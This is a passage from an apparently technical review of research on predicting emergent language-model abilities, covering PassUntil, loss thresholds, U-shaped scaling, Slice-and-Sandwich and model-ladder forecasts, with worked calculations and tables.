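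A continuous proxy wouldn't have helped. The contest scored Hindsight Neglect by the average negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer, after rescaling the probabilities of the two options to add up to one. The rescaling keeps the score from improving just because both answers become more probable, yet larger models still did worse, and the task won a prize for this. More attempts at each problem wouldn't have helped either. They can help distinguish a success rate of zero from one in ten thousand, but here the success rate was easy to measure and was falling.

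Wei and colleagues suggest that tasks like Hindsight Neglect contain an easier *distractor task*, such as reading off the outcome of the bet. They suggest that medium-sized models learn to do the distractor task, and only larger ones learn to ignore it and do the real task. They call this explanation speculative and didn't test it. PaLM's accuracy fell and then rose on six of the eleven winning tasks. The largest model beat the smallest on only two of those six, and of those two, it did well only on Hindsight Neglect.

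GPT-4's score is somewhat hard to interpret. McKenzie and colleagues couldn't tell whether the tested version had received further training from human feedback, and a comment on *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners* asked whether OpenAI had trained the model to avoid such mistakes. PaLM's result is easier to interpret because Google trained that model before the contest began.

Achiam and colleagues said they planned to refine their methods and register forecasts for a range of capabilities before future large training runs.

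### Sampling until an attempt passes

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), a group based mainly at Tsinghua University, set out to do publicly what OpenAI had done privately. They trained their own models for the study, *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, which they released in 2023.

The first experiments used four open models of 350 million to 1.4 billion parameters and two BIG-bench tasks. Emoji Movie asks which film a row of emoji describes, and Date Understanding asks questions such as what tomorrow's date is. Both tasks are hard for models of this size, but with up to 10,000 attempts per question, the models got most of the questions right at least once.

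Their measure, *PassUntil*, adapts the number of attempts to the difficulty of the problem. A model attempts a problem repeatedly, with a program grading each answer immediately, until it reaches r successes. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. For example, if r is 2 and the second success comes on attempt 5,000, the estimate is 0.04%. Easy problems finish after a few attempts, which leaves more compute for hard ones. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and capped attempts at 10,000 on HumanEval and 100,000 on the other tasks.

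Such a small r makes the estimates noisy. It also makes them too high on average, because a lucky early success produces a very large estimate. For a problem with a true success rate of 0.1%, the estimate averages about 0.7% when r is 1 and 0.2% when r is 2. Averaging over many problems doesn't remove this excess.

Measuring such low success rates also requires strict grading. An Emoji Movie answer counted as correct if the film's title appeared anywhere in it, and some titles, such as *It*, *Big* and *Soul*, are common words. Small and large models hit these titles about equally often, so the successes reflected luck. Hu and colleagues removed 9 of the 50 films for this reason, along with 3 of 50 date questions whose answers could be copied from the question. PassUntil also doesn't work on multiple-choice tasks such as Hindsight Neglect, because guessing alone produces successes far more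 often than a weak model's ability does.

### From token loss to a curve for the task

To extrapolate the success rates, Hu and colleagues derived a curve from the known behavior of loss. They assumed that the loss on each token of the right answer falls toward some minimum as a power of the model's size N. The probability of the full answer is the product of each token's probability given the correct tokens before it, so the token losses add up in the exponent.

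Three more assumptions simplify the result. A good enough model could always pass, so the minimum loss is zero. All tokens improve at the same rate a. And one particular answer accounts for nearly all the successes. The success rate, PU, is then

PU = exp(−c · N^(−a))

where c combines the constants for the individual tokens. Taking logarithms twice gives log(−log PU) = log c − a · log N, a straight line in log N. An investigator can therefore plot the weak models' results on this scale, draw a line through them and extend it.

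The simplest way to fit the line is to first average the success rates over all problems. But problems differ a lot, as two from HumanEval show.

| Model size (parameters) | Success on a hard problem | Success on an easy problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 billion | 0 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 billion | 0 | 5.1% |
| 0.2 billion | 0 | 35.1% |
| 0.5 billion | 0.06% | 36.3% |
| 0.9 billion | 0.19% | 56.8% |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81% | 79.7% |

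The easy problem accounts for most of the average of these two at every size. It will soon reach 100%, and after that the average can rise only through improvement on the hard problem, whose progress the average hides. Hu and colleagues therefore also fitted a separate curve to each problem and averaged the forecasts.

A curve needs several nonzero success rates, so this approach brings back the difficulty OpenAI had avoided by excluding problems. For problems with too few, Hu and colleagues used the loss on the reference solution. They first measured how loss and success rate were related on easier problems, where they had both. For the models trained only on code, −log PU was about 0.22 times the total loss on the reference solution. They then used the smaller models' losses to forecast the target model's loss on each hard problem, and converted that forecast into a success rate.

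The factor of 0.22 shows that the probability of one reference solution is a poor estimate of the success rate. The factor would be 1 if only that exact text counted. At a total loss of 50, a model would reproduce the reference solution about twice in 10²² attempts, but the fitted relationship gives a success rate of about 1 in 60,000. The assumption of one dominant answer fails for code because many different programs pass the same tests. It holds better for Date Understanding, where answers are short and fixed and the factor was 0.96.

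This approach keeps the hard problems in the forecast by assuming that a relationship measured on problems the models sometimes solve also applies to problems they have never solved. Hu and colleagues note that problems with the same loss can have different success rates, so the conversion is most reliable as an average over many problems.

### Four forecasts for one model size

Hu and colleagues trained two series of seven models each, one on code alone and the other on a mixture of code and ordinary text. The models in each series ranged from 36 million to 2.45 billion parameters and were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. In each series, the researchers fitted curves to the six smaller models and used them to forecast the performance of the largest. The largest model used about 2.5 times as much compute as the next largest, which had 1.54 billion parameters.

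| Task and series | Actual success rate | Forecast from the average | Error | Forecast from each problem | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code only | 5.99% | 6.55% | +9% | 5.99% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, mixed | 4.28% | 5.19% | +21% | 4.40% | +3% |
| Date Understanding, mixed | 0.35% | 0.38% | +9% | 0.35% | +2% |
| Emoji Movie, mixed | 0.26% | 0.24% | −9% | 0.31% | +19% |

The abstract reports only the smallest of the eight errors, 0.05%. That figure is partly luck, because it equals a gap of 0.003 percentage points, and even 10,000 attempts at every HumanEval problem would leave a random error of around 0.01 points in the measured success rate. Across the four tasks, fitting each problem separately cut the typical error from about 12% to 6%, but it made the Emoji Movie forecast worse.

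These forecasts are good, but they predict small numbers over a short distance. OpenAI's forecast extrapolated 400 times as far. The curve fitted to the average puts the 1.54-billion-parameter code model at 4.4%, so assuming no improvement from there would have given a forecast 26% too low for the target. The curve reduced that error to 9%.

None of the four success rates is close to usable. At 6%, a programmer would discard about 16 failed programs for each one that worked, and the Emoji Movie model named the right film about once in 380 tries. In practical terms, the target model didn't yet have these abilities, so the test can't show whether the method predicts their emergence.

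Hu and colleagues say they made the coding forecast before training the target. They describe no dated record of it, so it is safest to treat all four results as backtests.

### How far away is 50%?

The published curve for the code-only models makes it possible to ask when the ability would become usable. With N in billions of parameters, it is

PU = exp(−3.54 · N^(−0.29))

If the usable threshold is 50%, the exponent must equal −0.693, the natural logarithm of one half. N^0.29 must then be 3.54/0.693, or 5.11, so N is 5.11^(1/0.29), or about 280 billion parameters, more than a hundred times the size of the largest model in the study.

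If the exponent is 0.25 instead of 0.29, the curve's success rate at 2.45 billion parameters falls only from 6.5% to 5.9%, which is closer to the actual 5.99%. But the size needed for 50% rises to about 680 billion parameters. The second curve fits the smallest model less well, giving it about three times the success rate that the first curve does. Even so, the target's score is no reason to prefer the first curve, and a real trend could easily follow the first curve among small models and flatten slightly later.

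The difference is larger in compute, because the amount of training text grows with the model. At 20 tokens per parameter, reaching the threshold takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the first curve and 6 × 10²⁵ on the second, six times as much. The largest model in the study used 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A developer who started there and quadrupled training compute every year would reach the first figure in 6.8 years and the second in 8.1. The two forecasts differ by little more than half a percentage point at the target, but they place the threshold 16 months apart, even if the developer's spending is known exactly and the training recipe never changes.

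The other two tasks are worse. The published curve for Date Understanding has an exponent of 0.17 and reaches 50% at around 500 trillion parameters. The one for Emoji Movie has an exponent of 0.13 and reaches 50% at around 40 quadrillion. Hu and colleagues chose Emoji Movie because researchers often cite it as an ability that appears suddenly, but this curve has no sudden rise. It gives only 5% at 540 billion parameters, the size of the largest PaLM model.

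### Tasks that improved faster than the curve

Hu and colleagues then looked for tasks that didn't follow their curve. They chose eight BIG-bench tasks that test whether a model can pick up an unfamiliar pattern from examples. In one, called Dates, the model must turn "2015-10-22" into "!10!22!2015!" after seeing four solved examples. In another, called Identity, it only has to repeat a list. They used 20 questions per task and allowed up to 100,000 attempts per question.

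On the double-logarithmic scale, an ability that follows the curve gives a straight line sloping downward. For five of the eight tasks, the line bent down more and more steeply, meaning that success grew faster than the curve predicts, which Hu and colleagues call *accelerated emergence*. One of the five is a doubtful case. That task redefines the minus sign so that 10 − 10 makes 20, and success stayed at about 2% or below. Hu and colleagues describe its trend as inverse scaling.

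On the other three tasks, the smallest one or two models never succeeded, even with 100,000 attempts per question. Zero successes in two million attempts across twenty questions implies an average success rate below about 1.5 in a million, which is a tight upper limit but doesn't give a point on the curve. The method has "infinite resolution" only in theory, because the number of attempts is limited in practice.

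The curves for Dates and Identity climb to nearly 100%, so these two tasks, unlike the four in the forecasting test, did become usable within the series. But the forecasting formula failed on both. Hu and colleagues fitted curves to them with the largest model's results included, rather than trying to predict those results, and they say forecasting such tasks is still a long way off.

They also tested a popular explanation for sudden abilities, that a task has many steps and all of them must succeed. Suppose the success rate on each step follows the curve, with its own constants cᵢ and aᵢ. Multiplying the rates gives

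−log PU = c₁N^(−a₁) + c₂N^(−a₂) + …

Hu and colleagues prove that the logarithm of such a sum, plotted against log N, is a straight line if every step improves at the same rate and bends upward otherwise. Having many steps therefore makes growth slower than the curve. The fast-improving steps drive progress at first, and the slowest one limits it later.

For example, suppose a task has two steps, with c = 3 and a = 0.5 for the first and c = 1 and a = 0.1 for the second. At one billion parameters, the model succeeds 1.8% of the time, and extending the trend at that point forecasts 53% at 100 billion. The true figure is 39%, because by then the second step limits the model's success rate, so a forecaster would expect the ability too early.

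This is consistent with Schaeffer and colleagues' claim that long answers make accuracy appear to jump. On an ordinary plot, the two-step example still stays near zero and then climbs. If every step follows the curve, the theorem shows that multiplication can't explain growth faster than the curve. But the whole task can accelerate if one step does.

Their alternative explanation involves *circuits*, parts of a network that each carry out some computation. It assumes that a model contains several circuits that can solve the same task, and that its success rate is that of the best one. Each circuit gives a straight line on the double-logarithmic scale, and the model follows whichever line is lowest. The resulting curve bends downward where one circuit overtakes another, as the curves for the accelerating tasks do. For instance, a circuit that memorizes examples might lead in small models,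 and one that has learned the general rule might take over in larger ones.

The evidence for this is weak. Hu and colleagues fitted a blend of two circuits to the tasks and found it matched the data better than a single straight line. But the blend has four adjustable constants, two more than the line, and each task had data from at most seven models. They held out no models to test the fit, didn't look for the circuits inside the networks, and call their validation superficial.

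If the explanation is right, a forecast based on small models can be far too low. For example, one circuit might have c = 5 and a = 0.1, and another c = 12 and a = 0.6. In a model with one billion parameters, the first succeeds 0.7% of the time and the second about 6 times in a million, so nearly every success comes from the first. The first circuit determines the success rate up to almost six billion parameters, and a curve fitted to those models forecasts 4% at 100 billion. At that size, the second circuit would succeed 47% of the time. More attempts with the small models would measure the first circuit more precisely but would not correct the forecast.

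## 2024: abilities that jumped on the continuous measure too

Hu and colleagues' method of repeated attempts doesn't suit multiple-choice exams. The obvious continuous proxy for these is the probability a model assigns to the right option. In 2024, two groups found that on some exams this probability and accuracy both stayed flat, then began to rise at the same point.

### A threshold in training loss

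In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University plotted scores against training loss instead of model size. They trained three main models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models to completion.

| Models | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
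|---|---|---|---|
| 28 smaller models | 300 million to 6 billion | 33 to 500 billion | up to 9 × 10²¹ |
| Main model 1 | 1.5 billion | 3 trillion | 2.7 × 10²² |
| Main model 2 | 6 billion | 3 trillion | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Main model 3 | 32 billion | 2.5 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ |

There were twelve tasks, six in English and six similar ones in Chinese. When Du's group plotted scores against loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve. When they plotted scores against compute, on most tasks they didn't. Eight tasks, including trivia and reading comprehension, improved from the start. The other four stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. These were MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K in English and in Chinese. (A loss of 2.2 means that the model typically gives the right next token a probability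 of about 11%.)

Du and colleagues checked whether a continuous measure would remove the threshold on MMLU and C-Eval. The probability of the right option stayed at chance until the loss at which accuracy also began to rise. The Brier score, which in their version sums the squared errors on all four options, did improve earlier. But before the threshold it never got better than 0.75, the score of a model that gives every option 25% on every question. A model that always gives option A 100% scores 1.5. The early improvement therefore came from the models becoming less overconfident.

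The same reasoning weakens a well-known 2023 result, in which the mirage paper switched to the Brier score and LaMDA's jumps disappeared. Du and colleagues suspect that those plots divided the score by the number of options, because the smallest model's values would otherwise be too low. If so, chance is 0.25 with two options, 0.1875 with four and 0.16 with five, and only the largest model beat chance on the four tasks plotted, so most of the smooth part of the curves was worse than guessing.

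### What the threshold can forecast

Once someone has seen a threshold, it is useful. Call it η. Performance is at chance while the loss L is above η and improves as L falls below it. If the amount of training text is fixed and the loss falls with model size N as

L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

then the ability appears at N = N₀ · (η − L∞)^(−1/α). Here L∞ is the loss that no model of this kind can get below, and N₀ and α are constants fitted to smaller models.

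Suppose L∞ is 1.7 and α is 0.34, and a developer's current model has a loss of 2.5. To reach a threshold of 2.2, its loss has to fall from 0.8 above the minimum to 0.5 above it, which takes a model about 4 times as large. If the threshold is 2.15 instead, the model has to be 5.4 times as large.

The formula can't predict an ability's first appearance because η, the loss threshold, is not yet known. Until some model gets below a loss of 2.2, all the data are at chance, which fits a threshold of 2.1 as well as one of 1.9 or none at all. By contrast, even the tasks that improved faster than Hu and colleagues' curve predicted usually had small success rates to fit.

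All 28 smaller models scored close to chance on the four tasks. A forecaster with only those results could have predicted the loss of the 32-billion-parameter model, which used about fifty times as much compute as the largest of the 28, but would have had no reason to predict that it would score more than 25% on MMLU. MMLU and C-Eval are therefore misses for this proxy. Du and colleagues also conclude that extrapolating from models with higher loss can't predict such abilities.

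The other tasks wouldn't have helped much in predicting the jumps. Eight had been improving all along, and the four that jumped did so at about the same loss, so none jumped early enough to predict the rest.

It is also unclear how far the figure of 2.2 applies outside this experiment. Loss depends on the training text and how the developer splits it into tokens, so values from different model families aren't directly comparable. Du and colleagues couldn't look for the threshold in two public families, Pythia and LLaMA, because the largest Pythia model never beats chance on MMLU or GSM8K and LLaMA's developers didn't release checkpoints. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), a study of small models that recall and continue sequences, gives some support to the general idea of a loss threshold. Larger models learned each ability from fewer examples, but models of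 nearly all sizes learned it at about the same loss. That loss was around 0.065 for one ability and a little over 0.1 for another, so the abilities had separate thresholds, unlike those in Du's models.

### Questions that get worse as others improve

An average can stay flat while the scores behind it change. Tung-Yu Wu and Melody Lo of National Taiwan University, in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 public models on six multiple-choice tasks known for sudden jumps. They sorted each task's questions by difficulty, measured by how well the models below the jump had done on them.

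Their continuous proxy is a variant of the Brier score. It rescales the probabilities of the answer options to add up to one, then averages −(1 − p)² over the questions, where p is the rescaled probability of the right option. A perfect score is zero, and a model that gives each of four options 25% scores −0.56. On MMLU and on a BIG-bench arithmetic task, this measure also rose sharply after a long flat stretch.

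Performance on each group of questions was changing during that stretch. On the hardest questions, models got worse with scale and then better. On the easiest, they got better, then worse, and then steadily better. The two trends roughly canceled out in the average, and the jump came at about the point where models started to improve again on the easy questions. The table shows an easy question, about what people make from cacao seeds, and a hard one, about what changes when light reflects from a smooth surface.

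| Pythia model | Training compute (FLOP) | Probability of "chocolate" (easy group) | Probability of "none of these" (hard group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| 160 million | 2.9 × 10²⁰ | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| 1 billion | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 0.32 | 0.18 |

Wu and Lo offer two possible explanations, neither of which they tested. For the hard questions, they borrow the idea of a distractor task. One MMLU question asks where heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave the right answer the lowest probability of the four options, 0.18 on average, and gave 0.29 to the option that would be right without the negation. For the easy questions, they suggest *double descent*, a known pattern in which a network's error falls, rises and falls again as the network grows.

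Part of the pattern may come from the sorting itself. Suppose many medium-sized models share a bias toward option A. Questions whose right answer is A will then count as easy, and the others as hard. Smaller and larger models without this bias will do about equally well on both groups. The easy group's curve will therefore rise and fall, and the hard group's will fall and rise, even if no model has gained any ability. Wu and Lo applied the same sorting to three tasks on which models improve steadily, and the opposing curves didn't appear. This is some evidence against the explanation, but small models already had some ability on those tasks, so shared biases had less influence on which questions counted as easy. Sorting the questions with half of the models and plotting the other half would be a better check.

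### Slice-and-Sandwich

Wu and Lo turned the pattern into a forecasting method called *Slice-and-Sandwich*. They split the questions into three groups by difficulty and set the middle group aside. Using only models below a compute cut-off, they fitted one polynomial to the easy group's scores and another to the hard group's, extended both past the cut-off, and took the average:

F(x) = ½ · [F_easy(x) + F_hard(x)]

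where x is the logarithm of training compute. They then converted this average into accuracy with a straight line, also fitted to the models below the cut-off, and shifted the result so that its average matched those models' true accuracy.

Slice-and-Sandwich was tested on MMLU, the arithmetic task and a BIG-bench task called Persian-QA, with cut-offs of 3.2 × 10²², 6.3 × 10²² and 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP. It was compared with an ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to accuracy alone. On MMLU, only Slice-and-Sandwich forecast the rise. On arithmetic, both forecast a rise, but only Slice-and-Sandwich captured its acceleration. On another task, about analogies, Slice-and-Sandwich forecast too large a rise, while the S-shaped curve stayed flat.

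Wu and Lo show these forecasts as curves without giving numerical errors, which makes the method hard to compare with others. On MMLU, the forecast was too low for the hard group and too high for the easy group. Averaging the two forecasts reduced the error, but this was lucky and is hard to rely on for a new task.

This is a backtest, because the fit excluded every model above the cut-off. But the method was designed with knowledge of the jumps. Wu and Lo placed each cut-off by hand at the point where accuracy starts to rise sharply, which no one could identify without having seen the jump. This placement also meant that the forecast had almost no lead on the start of the jump.

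They chose the polynomial degrees to suit the shapes they had observed, using 5 for the easy group and 2 for the hard one. Other choices often did worse. Degree 7 for the easy group forecast poorly, as did degrees 4 and 6 for the hard group, and degree 3 for the easy group failed on Persian-QA. With the standard settings, the MMLU forecast also failed when they lowered the compute cut-off for models included in the fit by little more than a third, to 2.0 × 10²² FLOP.

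The method could also produce false alarms. A degree-2 curve fitted to scores that fall and then rise will always forecast further improvement, at an ever faster rate. Yet the largest PaLM model did well on only one of the six Inverse Scaling Prize tasks with that pattern. Wu and Lo also included no tasks on which even the largest models stay at chance.

### Competition from wrong answers

The probability of the right option is hard to forecast, even though loss is so regular. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for the reason by following the calculation of a multiple-choice score step by step. Using five model families and twelve benchmarks, they examined how closely each quantity in the calculation tracks training compute on each question.

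The calculation starts with the log-probability the model assigns to the text of the right answer, out of everything it could have written. Exponentiating this gives the raw probability. Dividing that by the total probability of all the offered choices gives the right answer's share among them. Accuracy is 1 if this share is larger than that of any other choice and 0 otherwise.

The table gives the results for ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. A correlation of 1 would mean that every increase in compute raised the score.

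| Quantity | Questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of the right answer | about 90% |
| Raw probability of the right answer | about 90% |
| Share among the offered choices | about 40% |
| Accuracy | fewer still |

The first step doesn't affect the correlations, because removing a logarithm doesn't change the order of the models. Most of the weakening happens at the next step, when the wrong answers enter the calculation. Switching from the share to the Brier score made little difference, so a smoother metric doesn't restore the correlations once the wrong answers are included. The same order of quantities held in at least 82% of cases across families, benchmarks and ways of summarizing the correlations.

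An invented question with four options shows how this happens. Each model in the table is larger than the one before.

| Model | Right answer | Strongest wrong answer | Other two together | Log-probability of the right answer | Right answer's share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | −3.9 | 29% | wrong |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.04 | −3.0 | 29% | wrong |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.08 | −2.1 | 30% | wrong |
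| 4 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −1.2 | 60% | right |

From model 1 to model 3, the right answer becomes six times as probable, but accuracy doesn't change because the wrong answers also become more probable. A forecaster who extends the log-probability trend from the first three models predicts the fourth model's value almost exactly, at about −1.2. But that value alone doesn't determine whether model 4 answers correctly. If the probability of the strongest wrong answer had kept growing at its earlier rate, it would have reached 0.5, and model 4 would have been wrong too.

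With four options, the model is always right when the correct option's share is above 50% and always wrong when it is below 25%. In between, the result depends on how the wrong options split the rest. At 40%, the model is right if the three wrong options have 20% each, and wrong if one of them has 50%.

These effects don't average out over a benchmark, because a shift of probability between two wrong answers matters only when one of them is nearly as probable as the right one. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong answer on every question, though they did not do the forecasting themselves. They found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together, but for a given probability of the right answer, that of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Later methods that first predict the loss on an answer and then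 convert it into accuracy face the same problem.

The correlations are also limited evidence that the jumps could be foreseen, because a quantity that stays almost flat and then jumps still has a perfect rank correlation with compute if it never falls. The researchers held out no larger model, so the 90% figure doesn't show that anyone could have extrapolated the log-probabilities accurately.

Wu and Lo tried a version of their measure that uses the raw probability instead of the share. On arithmetic and Persian-QA, the sharp rise disappeared, which fits this account, but the smoother measure also tracked accuracy less closely. On MMLU, the sharp rise remained, so competition between the options can't be the whole explanation there.

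### One question, one training run

Later studies looked for jumps that averaging over questions couldn't have produced. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed single prompts through the training of Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten copies of each size with different random starting weights. In one task, the prompt contains a string followed by the same string without its last token, and the model has to supply that token.

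The probability of the right token stayed very small, then jumped between consecutive checkpoints. The jump happened at a different time in each copy, and some copies of the smaller models never learned the task. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and at 160 million parameters and above, all ten copies learned it.

Baherwani and colleagues also traced the jump to changes in the models' *attention heads*, the components that determine which earlier tokens a model draws on at each point. When they copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it, the earlier checkpoint gained most of the ability. This is good evidence that the jump was real, at least for simple copying and pattern tasks in small models.

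Different prompts for the same task jumped at different times, so an average over many prompts would have risen gradually and hidden the jumps. With Wu and Lo's questions, averaging instead hid gradual change. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, found something similar to the hidden jumps in the training loss. They split the changes in loss into components and grouped examples that changed alike. Some groups showed sudden changes that their ordinary loss curves concealed, and some pairs of groups moved in opposite directions.

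Averaging over training runs can also make a jump look gradual. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 copies of a small model at each of several sizes and tested whether they could add numbers longer than those in their training data. At many sizes the copies fell into two clusters, those that could and those that couldn't. The share of successful copies rose gradually with size over most of the range, but the most common result jumped. A normal model family has one model of each size, so it will usually show the jump. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

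They found the same clusters on MMLU. Since training many large models from scratch is too expensive, they took a Qwen2.5 model with 500 million parameters, reset its last layers to random values, and trained it further on mixtures of news and MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. When a tenth of the text was MMLU, some copies scored near 0% because they didn't produce valid multiple-choice answers, and others scored 25% or more. The loss on the answers also formed two clusters, while the ordinary training loss formed only one. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored roughly at chance or better every time.

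Zhao and colleagues attribute the jump on MMLU to models learning the multiple-choice format. If so, asking the same questions without lettered options might have revealed the knowledge earlier. A few lucky copies succeeded at sizes well below the one at which most did, which could serve as a warning, but finding them took hundreds of training runs. A single small model would probably have failed, and its proxy would have looked as flat as its score.

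Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of models, conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them, and that it remains an open question which jumps in behavior reflect a real change inside the model. (Wu also co-wrote Wu and Lo, which is part of the evidence.) Zhao's *From Approximation to Emergence* proposes that a claimed jump should survive a change of metric, a split by difficulty, a change of prompt and a search for the mechanism behind it. The jump on the copying task comes close to meeting this standard. The jump on MMLU survives a change of metric, but the split by difficulty is still in doubt, because Du and colleagues report averages over the whole benchmark, and Wu and Lo sorted the questions using some of the models whose scores they plotted. If the questions were sorted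 independently and scores in every group stayed flat until the loss reached 2.2, averaging over the groups couldn't explain the jump.

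## 2024 to 2025: from answer loss to accuracy in larger models

Developers planning a large training run usually care more about predicting the model's score than about whether a jump is real. By 2024, a common method for predicting the score had two steps. Developers use small models to predict the large model's loss on the correct answers, then convert that loss into accuracy with a curve also fitted to results from small models.

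Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, write the first step as

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters on the right are constants fitted to the small models. L is the *answer loss*, which is the log-probability proxy with its sign reversed, divided by the length of the answer in bytes. The second step is an S-shaped curve:

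accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

The constant b is the score at chance, a is the total rise above it, L₀ is the loss at which half of that rise has occurred, and k sets the steepness.

How much an error in the first step matters depends heavily on where the target falls on this curve. Suppose a task has four options, so b is 25% and a is 75%, with L₀ = 0.8 and k = 10.

| True answer loss | True accuracy | Forecast if the predicted loss is 5% too high | Forecast if it is 10% too high |
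|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 26.3% | 25.7% | 25.4% |
| 1.0 | 33.9% | 30.7% | 28.6% |
| 0.8 | 62.5% | 55.1% | 48.3% |
| 0.6 | 91.1% | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| 0.4 | 98.7% | 98.4% | 98.0% |

A 5% error in loss causes an error of more than seven points in accuracy in the middle of the loss-to-accuracy curve, where a jump happens, but less than one point at either end.

The second step also needs some small models whose accuracy has already begun to rise above chance. If every model in the fit has a loss of 1.2 or more, a curve with k = 7 and L₀ = 0.63 matches the one above to within 0.2 points over that range, a difference few benchmarks could detect. At a loss of 0.8, however, it gives 42.5% instead of 62.5%. But when the fitted models already score above chance, a good forecast shows that steady gains are predictable and provides little evidence about whether jumps are.

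### Sixteen small models and two large ones

Bhagia and colleagues trained a *model ladder* of four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with each size trained on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The targets were two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. All the models shared an architecture and a mix of training text.

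The whole ladder used 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, 3.2% of the compute for the smaller target and 1.3% of that for the larger. The largest run in the ladder used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the two targets used roughly 80 and 200 times as much compute as that run. The table gives the errors as percentages of the true values.

| Task | 7B: error in loss | 7B: error in accuracy | 13B: error in loss | 13B: error in accuracy |
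|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a description) | 0.3% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 2.0% | 1.0% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 4.3% | 2.0% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 4.2% | 18.5% | 4.7% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 1.3% | 10.6% | 0.9% | 7.8% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 13.3% | 9.4% | 16.0% | 11.4% |
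| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 7.0% | 16.9% | 9.4% | 17.5% |

On the first four tasks, the forecasts were within two points of the true accuracy for both targets. Across all eight tasks, the average error was about four points. The two ARC forecasts were too low because the first step overestimated the loss.

The error in predicted accuracy can be much smaller or larger than the error in predicted loss. For the 13B model, the predicted loss on CommonsenseQA was off by 18.5%, but the predicted accuracy was off by only 4.7%. On OpenBookQA, the predicted loss was almost exact and the predicted accuracy was still off by 7.8%, so the error came from converting loss to accuracy. The errors from the two steps can also offset each other. Bhagia and colleagues left Winogrande out of their eight tasks because its results were noisy. Their accuracy forecast for the 7B model on that task was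 off by 23.7% when they used the model's actual loss, but by 8.9% when they used the predicted loss, which was itself off by 4.5%.

Bhagia and colleagues also tried other measures in place of the answer loss. Using loss on ordinary web text cut the prediction error for the 7B model from 16.9% to 1.4% on ARC Challenge, but raised it from 1.4% to 4.5% on HellaSwag. Accuracy is hard to forecast because wrong options compete with the right one, yet using a loss that also counts the wrong options raised the MMLU error from 1.3% to 18.3%. The best measure therefore depended on the task, and the researchers compared the measures when they already knew the target models' scores. Without those scores, a forecaster would have had only the rough guide that errors tended to be larger on tasks where a small model's loss fluctuated more from checkpoint to checkpoint.

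None of this tested a jump. On CommonsenseQA, for example, the largest ladder model already answered about 64% of the questions correctly, where guessing gives 20%. Bhagia and colleagues also had the models score the text of each option separately instead of choosing from a lettered list. They note that in the lettered format, ability doesn't emerge until a model has several billion parameters, and the ladder stopped at 1.3 billion. The MMLU forecast is therefore for a version of the exam in which small models improve steadily. In the lettered version, which produced the well-known jump, the ladder models would have shown no rise in accuracy for the second step to fit.

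*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) later used the ladder to forecast the 13B model's performance on 30 tasks, including mathematics and programming problems that small models mostly can't solve.

| Task | Error in the forecast score | Error in the forecast answer loss |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 38.6% | 5.9% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| Minerva MATH (harder mathematics) | 11.9% | 1.9% |
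| HumanEval (short programs) | 9.2% | 7.9% |

These are the closest the ladder comes to a jump, and the forecasts lost most of their accuracy in the conversion from loss to score. On MBPP, a forecaster would have predicted the 13B model's loss on the reference programs almost exactly, but would still have been off by a quarter on how many problems it solved. Expert-solution proxies, which researchers tested in 2026, rely on the same kind of loss. The score is sometimes easier to forecast than the loss. On SQuAD, a reading test, the forecast error was 27.8% for the loss and 7.6% for the score.

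Heineman and colleagues also measured how much the 13B model's scores fluctuated over its last 30 checkpoints. Tasks with larger fluctuations had larger forecast errors (correlation 0.65). When a forecast's error is smaller than these fluctuations, its accuracy is partly luck.

### ARC Challenge and Llama 3

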